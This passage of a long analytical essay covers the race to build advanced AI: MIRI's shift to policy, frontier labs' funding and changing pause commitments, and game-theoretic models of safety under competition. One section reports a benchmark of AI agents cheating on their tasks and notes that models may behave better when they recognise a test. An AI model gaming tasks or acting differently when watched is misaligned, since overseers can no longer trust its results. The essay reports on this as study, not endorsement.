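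Muehlhauser agreed that friendly AI was extremely hard but thought that not trying would be worse. He didn't think building tools instead of agents solved the problem. Agents are more powerful, he argued, so even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

AI companies began with systems that mostly answered questions and then, as Muehlhauser expected, turned them into agents that work for hours by themselves. But useful AI also arrived long before superintelligence, as Karnofsky expected. It came from large companies using methods that the institute's theory barely covered.

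### From building AI to stopping it

Karnofsky and Amodei met the institute's leaders again in October 2013, after it had become MIRI. Yudkowsky described its mission as "just go do it", according to the transcript MIRI (2014) released. He said the work did not necessarily have to happen in MIRI's basement, but whoever did it would have to care far more about safety than any existing AI project did. They would have to care from the start, because he did not expect anyone to make a finished system safe afterwards.

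MIRI (2014) also published a summary of the disagreements. Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to do useful work on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it hard. Amodei also thought one of Yudkowsky's standard examples of a goal gone wrong was implausible, in which an AI told to maximise smiling faces fills the universe with them. Amodei, who later ran one of the leading AI companies, was therefore more hopeful than Yudkowsky about both the technology and other people.

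Wei Dai, who had opposed the plan since 2004, argues in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that it was a bad one even given what people knew at the time. A small team could not be confident that it had found every hidden flaw. The plan was therefore pointless if the team was cautious, because it would never switch its AI on, and reckless if the team was willing to switch it on anyway. A commenter defending MIRI accepted most of this but thought the alternatives were no better, since a large international project would probably have the same hidden flaws and the same temptation to seize power.

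MIRI itself gave up for technical reasons, as Malo Bourgon describes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The institute worked mainly on mathematical foundations from 2013 and began a more engineering-heavy research push in 2017. In December 2020 its leaders wrote that this push had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

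Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, said MIRI made the change because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and politicians had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. He still thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan he knew of. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares now think people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. One colleague disagreed in a note to the same post, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength.

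MIRI can now afford the team it wanted in 2011, but it no longer believes such a team could succeed. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and around $8 million in 2026. It has since received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

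### The cost of staying in front

Even a team with the right theory would now need an enormous amount of money. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) gives these plans for capital spending in 2026.

| Organisation | Amount | Multiple of the institute's 2011 budget |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute, 2011 (all spending) | About $500,000 | 1 |
| Meta, 2026 | Up to $145 billion | 290,000 |
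| Microsoft, 2026 | About $170 billion | 340,000 |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Up to $205 billion | 410,000 |
| Amazon, 2026 | About $220 billion | 440,000 |

Together the four companies plan to spend up to $740 billion, which is $500,000 about every 21 seconds. The comparison exaggerates how much money a company needs to enter the field, because much of this spending is for cloud services and other products, and an AI company can rent computers instead of building them. Some people, including the commenter who defended MIRI, still think superintelligence needs better ideas more than it needs chips. But nobody has reached the front of the field on a budget like MIRI's. Four companies whose founders worried about AI risk found much more money, and each had to decide what to offer in return.

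Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had learned of the idea of AGI from a talk by Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel, who invested. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. Hassabis later said on DeepMind's podcast that, as AGI came close, it might be best to pause and study the systems in minute detail. Only a project with a comfortable lead could do that safely. DeepMind sold itself to Google in 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million, and Google promised to set up an ethics board. The sale gave DeepMind access to Google's computers and money but ended its independence. Its Gemini 4 is one of the three strongest publicly available model families.

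**OpenAI.** In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December, with pledges of $1 billion. In emails that OpenAI published in 2024, Musk had told colleagues by late 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that they needed billions a year. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and took $1 billion from Microsoft. As of December 2026, its best model is close behind Anthropic's.

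Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the founding idea as a "Race to the Top", in which a company that builds AI carefully can develop safety methods for others to adopt, and its good practices will attract staff and customers until rivals feel they have to match them. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He says the strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others.

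Anthropic has made a much plainer first-mover argument to investors. In 2023 TechCrunch obtained fundraising documents in which the company sought up to $5 billion and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. By the end of 2026 Anthropic was narrowly ahead on one leading index, and its competitors were still close enough to catch up.

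Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to make a safe superintelligence their first and only product, so that commercial pressure could not distort the work. The company raised about $3 billion in its first year, which is a large sum for a small team with nothing to sell, but less than 2 per cent of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever was less sure about going straight to superintelligence, partly because people might need to see powerful AI to take it seriously. The company has stayed out of the market, and none of the strongest public models in December 2026 is its work. Outsiders can't tell whether it has a lead.

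People who began with safety in mind have done very well in the competition. All three leading companies either had such founders or, in Google's case, bought a company that did. A reputation for care may have helped. At the start of 2026, FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranked five companies on models, data, computing power, talent and the automation of research. Anthropic came last on data and computing power, and its average rank was worse than Google's. FutureSearch still picked it to lead by the end of the year because it came first on talent and research automation. FutureSearch also credited Anthropic with the strongest sense of mission and the fewest departures.

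Amodei says that when candidates join his company because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. His account is self-interested but plausible, since skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. The recruiting advantage also depends on researchers believing the company is careful, which gives it a reason to look careful as well as to be careful.

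### Whether winning changes the winner

The 2011 plan assumed that the people who won would be much the same as the people who started, but none of the companies has stayed the same. DeepMind spent years asking for more independence, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had refused. OpenAI's non-profit parent once controlled the whole company and capped what investors could earn. It kept the power to appoint the company's board in an October 2025 reorganisation, but now holds only about a quarter of the shares, slightly fewer than Microsoft.

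Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes a growing split between Anthropic and the safety community that once supported it. Several prominent safety researchers broke with the company in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. A few days before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it was not a safe AI company. On the day trading began, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke to them.

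An organisation can change its policy without having been corrupted by success. MIRI abandoned its original plan when it had no investors, products or lead to protect. People learn things over fifteen years, and an organisation that never changed its mind would also be worrying. A more useful test is whether a company's changes tend to favour its commercial interests. Promises about pausing are a good place to apply this test, because pausing would cost a company more than any other precaution.

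| Company | What it said earlier | What its policy says more recently |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | A pause near AGI might be best (Hassabis, on the company's podcast) | Google DeepMind may adopt its safety measures only if others adopt similar ones (2025 framework) |
| OpenAI | It would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and assist it (2018 charter) | It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones (2025 framework) |
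| Anthropic | It would pause training if its safety measures fell behind (2023 policy) | It follows its own plan whatever others do, but cannot promise alone to meet the stricter standard it recommends (July 2026 policy) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Safety would always stay ahead of capabilities (2024 announcement) | The founding announcement gave outsiders no way to check this |

OpenAI's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that is closer to AGI is the nearest any company has come to a written answer to the first-mover problem. If the goal is for a careful project to be first, it should not matter which one. Under the charter, a typical trigger for helping is a better-than-even chance that the rival will succeed within two years. Some forecasters now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, so that condition no longer looks remote. But OpenAI itself judges whether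 a rival is safety-conscious and ahead. The leading companies are only months apart, so each can honestly believe that it is about as close to AGI as the others and at least as careful. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets the test.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's promise was more specific. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026.

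Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has also promised to keep to the industry-wide standard where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on December 2.

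Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the revision the most significant so far. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its word, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. He asks why anyone else should keep a commitment of this kind if Anthropic can't.

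The reasoning is sound up to a point, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had rivals and they were only lightly regulated. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that the situation it is worried about, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones take over, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise in advance because it expected that the promise might become hard to keep, which is when a promise to pause is most valuable.

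The two standards differ most for AI that automates research. Anthropic meets the policy's threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress reaches double its earlier pace and AI is a plausible cause. METR's October estimate of 1.9 times used a somewhat different baseline, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic has reached the threshold, but the company must be close.

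At this threshold, the policy recommends that every developer make a strong case that even state-backed groups could not do much more harm by stealing or misusing its models. That would take security at roughly RAND's fourth level. The policy also recommends controls that would stop any insider, including the chief executive, from misusing the AI, which would partly address the worry that a careful winner might turn into a tyrant. Anthropic's own firm plans are more modest. They include ambitious research projects on security, complete records of its AI development that AI systems search for problems, and published risk reports that outside experts review.

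### A six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders.

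This looks like care in the sense relevant to premise 5, because the company accepted a delay that a rival could use to gain ground. In spring, OpenAI's lead on Epoch AI's index was about three months. A six-week delay would use up half of a lead that size if everyone else carried on, and the same delay loses more ground as research speeds up. The actual loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic's researchers can keep working on other things while the training run waits.

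Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that shareholders will forbid caution. But rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend and may have raised the price, and six weeks is a short delay. Shareholders might be much less tolerant of a year's delay in which a rival took Anthropic's customers.

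Amodei wants the law to go further, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company can use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap between the two figures gives a rough idea of how careful the company thinks it can be on its own. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by mid-January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

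In his essay, Amodei still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He has therefore dropped the race between companies from his account of Anthropic's purpose but kept the race between countries. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint matters because the promise to stop is only as reliable as the judgement of whoever decides whether AI can be built safely. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, which should at least make that judgement easier to challenge.

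### Measuring care

Premise 5 assumes that some projects are more careful than others, and donors, employees and governments need a way to tell which ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence under present conditions, asks independent experts to grade AI companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control.

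These grades are a year old and rely heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes good policies scores well before anyone knows whether it will follow them. The grades are also unlikely to show how companies would differ in their behaviour with a decisive lead, which is the difference that matters most to the first-mover argument.

Behaviour is easier to test in models. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), by the security company Gray Swan, measured how often AI agents cheated on their tasks across 25 scenarios.

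| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 per cent |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 per cent |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 per cent |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 per cent |

Cheating rates are a poor basis for ranking companies. The two Google models differ by about 55 percentage points, while the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI are all within about 7 points of one another. The rates apply to particular models in particular tests, and don't measure how well a company protects its weights, what it does with its unreleased systems, or whether it would delay a product that failed. A low rate could also come from a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them.

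Still, both measures separate the three leading companies from xAI, which did badly on each. The world would probably be somewhat safer if one of the three came first than if the least careful company did. The evidence is too thin and too mixed to show which of the three is safest. Anthropic has the strongest public identity as a safety company and has announced a costly delay, but OpenAI's best model cheated about a fifth as often as Anthropic's. Someone who joined or funded one of them to beat the other two would be relying on a difference in care that nobody has yet measured.

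## How less careful competitors change the decision to race

A careful project may not be able to stay careful when a less careful rival is close behind, because safety work takes time that the rival can use to catch up. In an early paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong argued that a disaster would harm everyone, while whoever built advanced AI first would get most of the gains. They expected the countries that were most optimistic or cavalier about risk to take the lead. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent because its scientists thought a chain reaction in the atmosphere extremely improbable, so nobody had to decide whether a decisive weapon was worth a serious risk of global catastrophe.

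### How a close rival limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of the problem. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

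A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. At enmity 0 it doesn't mind who wins, while at enmity 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know how capable each of them is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can win only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It has no reason to lower its safety as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

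With a lead of 0.3 and enmity 1, the leader can stay ahead only by keeping safety down to 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, the follower could win with safety just under 0.5, and would prefer a nearly even chance of success to none. At enmity 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.6 with the same lead, because the follower also gains something if the leader succeeds.

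These teams all have the same preferences, and competition alone makes the winner dangerous. A team that cared more about safety than the others could be more careful, but it would then win less often.

### More teams and more information

When all the teams know each other's capability, safety depends on the gap between the two most capable teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average gap with n teams is μ/(n + 1), so each extra team shrinks the gap on average. With μ and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

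A higher μ means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. The table applies the paper's formulas with μ at 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0 per cent | 60 per cent | 0 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Only its own | 33 per cent | 67 per cent | 19 per cent | 44 per cent |
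| Everyone's | 42 per cent | 67 per cent | 23 per cent | 45 per cent |

Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because no team knows that it is weak or that a rival is close. Such a team expects to win one time in n. If it lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. It also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These balance at s = μ/(en), which is complete safety for two teams when μ = 2. A team that learns its own capability lowers its safety if it is weak. If teams know everyone's capability, even a very strong leader lowers its safety when the runner-up is close.

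More competitors can make the outcome safer in one situation, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. An extra team then makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking risks. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability, at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

Today's AI companies are closest to the table's bottom row, since test results show roughly where each of them stands and the top three are close together. But teams in this model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. It finds that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, because a company that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger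 lead before its rival reacts. Learning that a rival is close tempts a company to hurry, but being able to see that the rival has paused makes it safer to pause too.

### Short races and long ones

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, asked which strategies would spread if projects copied whatever worked for others. In their model, a project that skips precautions moves s times as fast as a safe one, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses its winnings. Another strategy is to start out safe and then copy the rival's last move.

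In a short race, the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way. Two projects split the prize equally whether both are safe or both are unsafe. Unsafe projects finish s times as fast, which makes the prize worth s times as much per round, but they lose it with probability p. If p is greater than 1 − 1/s, both projects do better when both are safe than when both are unsafe.

An unsafe project also beats a safe one and takes the whole prize. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, an unsafe project has an expected payoff of 0.75s(1 − p), compared with 0.25 for a safe one. A project therefore does better by being safe only if p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe projects are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, everyone would be better off if all projects were safe, but unsafe behaviour still spreads. Projects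 that always skipped precautions made up 81 per cent of the simulated population when p was 75 per cent, and disappeared when it was 90 per cent.

The copying strategy doesn't help much in a short race, because an unsafe rival gains a decisive head start in the first round. In a very long race, where the profits of each round matter more than the distant prize, the strategy helps keep most projects safe even when outsiders rarely catch unsafe ones. A short race is more dangerous with more competitors, because at least one is more likely to skip precautions. Han and colleagues add that announcing the imminent arrival of AGI could make projects less careful. The case for safety is probably stronger than in their model, which includes only the harm a disaster does to the competitors.

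Experiments with people give similar results. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game in which each company chooses every round between moving one step safely, at a cost, and moving one and a half steps unsafely, with a growing risk of a setback. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. The company in front when it ends wins the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people who had fallen behind chose unsafe development more often, and that players responded to what their opponent had just done. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Results from a small game can't show what a company board would do, but they suggest that a careful leader should expect the most danger from rivals that are behind.

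### Publishing the research

A project can also change how close the race is by publishing its work. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, argued that publishing methods and code would leave developers differing mainly in computing power and data, so more of them would be near the front. A leader might then be unable to pause. For example, if the work needed to control an AI takes six months and can start only once the rest of the system is finished, a team that does the work in a tight race may lose its lead to one that skips it. The same applies to precautions that weaken the product, such as those that make a safe AI run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

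A larger field is also more likely to include somebody willing to go ahead without safeguards. If each rival has an independent one-in-ten chance of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 27 per cent with three rivals and 65 per cent with ten.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached the opposite conclusion for complete openness, where every company immediately publishes every finding. No company can then get ahead, so none gains by hurrying. Each company's research also advances all the others, so the company bears the full risk that its research adds. In Gan's model, the companies therefore slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

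Bostrom and Gan disagree mostly about how complete the openness is. In Bostrom's scenario, everyone shares the groundwork, but one team can still win by being the first to add the final piece. Gan accepts that real companies publish late and keep some research private, so Bostrom's scenario is closer to today's industry. Bostrom's objection doesn't apply to safety methods, which he thought developers should share.

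### Whether a careful project should enter

A careful project that has not yet joined the race has to weigh the competition it would add against the good it could do by winning. Suppose that if it stays out, a rival will build superintelligence with a risk r of catastrophe. If it enters, it has a chance q of winning, with a lower risk c, but the extra competition raises the risk by d whoever wins. The total risk if it enters is qc + (1 − q)r + d, so entering reduces the risk only if q(r − c) is greater than d.

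Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 0.25, r is 0.4 and c is 0.2. Entry helps only if the added competition raises the risk by less than 5 percentage points. If it adds 3 points, the total risk falls from 40 to 38 per cent, but if it adds 8, the total risk rises to 43 per cent.

Nobody has measured d for the real industry. In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, when μ is 2, enmity is 1 and every team's capability is known to all, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 42 to 53 per cent. That 11-point rise is more than twice the limit in the illustration. An eleventh team adds only about 1.5 points. On this evidence, a founder intensifies the race most by entering an uncrowded field, although all the teams in the model have the same attitude to safety.

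The calculation also leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- The entrant may take its chance of winning from another careful project. If the project it displaces has a risk of 25 per cent, the limit falls from 5 points to 1.25.
- A project may be able to win more often only by becoming less careful. If it doubles its chance of winning to 50 per cent but its own risk rises to 35 per cent, the limit is 2.5 points.
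- It may do good without winning, as Anthropic hopes to do by setting an example. If its safety research lowers the rival's risk by 4 points, that is worth another 3 points, because the rival wins three-quarters of the time.
- Winning may not stop the rival. If both projects eventually build superintelligence and either system could cause a catastrophe independently, the risk is 1 − 0.8 × 0.6, or 52 per cent.

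The first-mover argument is especially weak if finishing first doesn't bring a decisive advantage, because a careful winner then adds its own risk to the rival's instead of replacing it. In that case, joining the race helps only if the careful project's AI or safety methods can protect people from the rival's AI.

Founders also have to estimate their own c, and people who think they are unusually careful are the most likely to enter. If a founder's true c is 0.4, the same as the rival's, any added competition makes the world less safe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls a related problem the "Saviour's Trap", in which competitors that differ in their beliefs about safety, or in how much they invest in it, have different reasons to go first.

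### Spending a lead on safety

A leading project has to decide how much of its lead to give up. Suppose it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if it wins and 40 per cent if its rival does. The total risk is then 31 per cent. A long period of safety work would halve the leader's risk to 15 per cent, but the rival might overtake it in the meantime.

If the leader cares only about preventing a catastrophe, the safety work is worthwhile as long as its chance of winning stays above 36 per cent. Without that work, the leader is only slightly safer than its rival, so its winning would do little to prevent a catastrophe. A leader that also wants to win will accept less risk of losing. It would stop giving up its lead for safety once its chance of winning fell to 65 per cent if its enmity, as Armstrong and his co-authors define it, were 0.5, or to 74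 per cent if its enmity were 1. These numbers are also invented, but they show a way to test a company that says it is racing for the sake of safety. Such a company should be willing to take a large risk of losing its lead to make its own AI safer.

The value of a lead also depends on when the leader uses it. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. If that is roughly right, a leader should save most of its lead until then, when it also has the actual system to work on. But a lead in time can shrink as research speeds up, and a six-month lead that shrank to 18 days would be too short for Bostrom's six months of control work.

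A leader unwilling to stop also gets less from its safety research. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much of this research consists of tests for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. The results are of little use to a project that will go ahead whatever they show. If racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation, or to use it for safety work, before the next one replaces it.

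Fudenberg and Koh found that companies interested only in profit may still choose to slow down. In their model, two companies compete while safety advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the most advanced AI is ahead of safety, a disaster is possible, and it would cause both companies to lose all future profits. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high enough, the leader advances a chosen distance beyond what is safe and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up, while the follower keeps racing. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can be an equilibrium.

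Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both companies race, and safety advances at half their top speed. By the paper's formula, both would be better off slowing to the pace of safety if racing carried more than about a 10 per cent risk of disaster a year. They might still race, because neither wants to be the only one to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which uses a similar model, companies facing a high risk want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't observe one another well, each waits for the other to stop first.

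Gan also compares restraint by one company with a rule that binds every company. In the main example, three racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopts the limit, the others slow down only partly, and most of the benefit is lost. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

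In the model, computing power doubles every six months, so halving the share used for capability research delays the end of takeoff by only about four months. To make the takeoff last 69 months, each company would have to cut that share from 50 per cent to roughly 0.06 per cent. A careful company that did this alone would be unlikely to stay ahead.

In the same model, safety rules that don't limit speed reduce the risk much less. If every company had to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. In late September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan thinks the audits could reduce risk but expects the race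 to continue at the same pace, since each company still gains as much by going faster.

### Stopping from behind

A follower can sometimes make the winner safer by leaving the race. Take two teams with a gap of 0.3 and enmity 0.5. The leader can stay ahead with safety of up to 0.6. At 0.6, the follower's expected payoff is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If the follower leaves for good, the leader can choose complete safety, which raises the follower's payoff to 0.5 and the leader's from 0.6 to 1. At enmity 1, the follower gets nothing whether or not it leaves, so it has no reason to leave.

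The leader has to know that the follower has stopped and cannot quickly start again, and it must use the extra time for safety rather than for building a more powerful system. Other competitors also limit the benefit. If a third team is 0.4 behind the leader, the leader can raise its safety only to 0.8, and the team that stopped gets 0.4. A company that stops would also give up whatever it could earn in second place, which may be a great deal if superintelligence brings no decisive advantage.

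Stopping is most attractive to a follower that has almost no chance of winning and trusts the leader's intentions. OpenAI's charter promise to assist a safety-conscious rival is a version of this option. The experiment with people suggests that followers often do the opposite, because falling behind makes unsafe development more tempting. If alignment is very hard, a short pause may achieve little, since stopping helps only if it gives the leader enough time to solve a real problem.

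### When a country should race

The argument for racing is usually about countries. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes the argument, summarizes it as "if we don't build it, then they will". According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the argument rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, the first country to control it gains a decisive advantage, other countries' security depends on which country that is, and some rival is racing or likely to. Supporters also argue that safety researchers need advanced AI to study and to help with their work, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

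On these assumptions, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer neither racing to both racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from this view and change the payoffs step by step. The table shows one country's payoffs.

| Assumptions | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
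| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing also makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation has further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 5p from holding back and 1 + 2p from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one-third. In the top row, racing is better at any value of p. The two philosophers warn against relying on the exact numbers, and only the order of the payoffs determines which kind of dilemma the countries face.

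If the rival is certain to race, racing has the higher payoff in every row. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do in that case, partly because human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance. They think such certainty is unrealistic because one country's choice affects the other's. Racing convinces the rival that it needs to race too, while a country that holds back can still use diplomacy or deterrence.

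In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two of the main assumptions behind racing: that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. But they argue that both make racing more dangerous, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack before the project is finished. The leader avoids this danger only if the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't find out about the project, or thinks it can win the race itself. In the last case, the leader's victory is not assured.

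In their version of the payoffs, each country gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. Holding back is better if the rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same, so even imperfect verification might be enough to justify restraint. The result depends heavily on the low value they give to winning a race. A government that thought it could win safely would not rate victory so far below mutual restraint.

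Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government concerned only with its own survival would build superintelligence. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, with a result it considers equally bad. Building is then the smaller risk, but if American restraint would reduce the chance of China going ahead to 5 per cent, holding back would be. The decision depends on how much one country's restraint changes the other's behaviour, which is also the main point on which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree with supporters of racing.

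### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are We Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates how bad a loss of control would have to be before a government preferred a moratorium. In its model, a country either pauses, which removes the risk, or races with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If its rival has paused, racing also raises the country's chance of winning, from 50 to 82 per cent in an even contest where small differences in capability matter a lot.

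The next table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race. Each number is how many times greater the harm from a loss of control must be than the benefit of a safe win. In the uneven race, the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both countries made the same choice.

| A country pauses if | Even race | Uneven race, leader | Uneven race, follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its rival also pauses | Above 1.6 | Always | Above 3.6 |
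| Its rival races | Above 8.9 | Above 1.4 | Above 16.4 |

In an even race, both countries race if the cost is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 each wants to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9 each would pause whatever the other did.

In the uneven race, the leader pauses and the follower races when the value is between 1.4 and 3.6. The leader still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and prefers that to adding a risk of its own. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither has to trust the other. So in this model, a moratorium is easier to reach with a clear lead than in an even race, as long as both governments fear a catastrophe enough. A smaller prize also helps. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 moves the lower threshold in an even race from 1.6 to 0.8.

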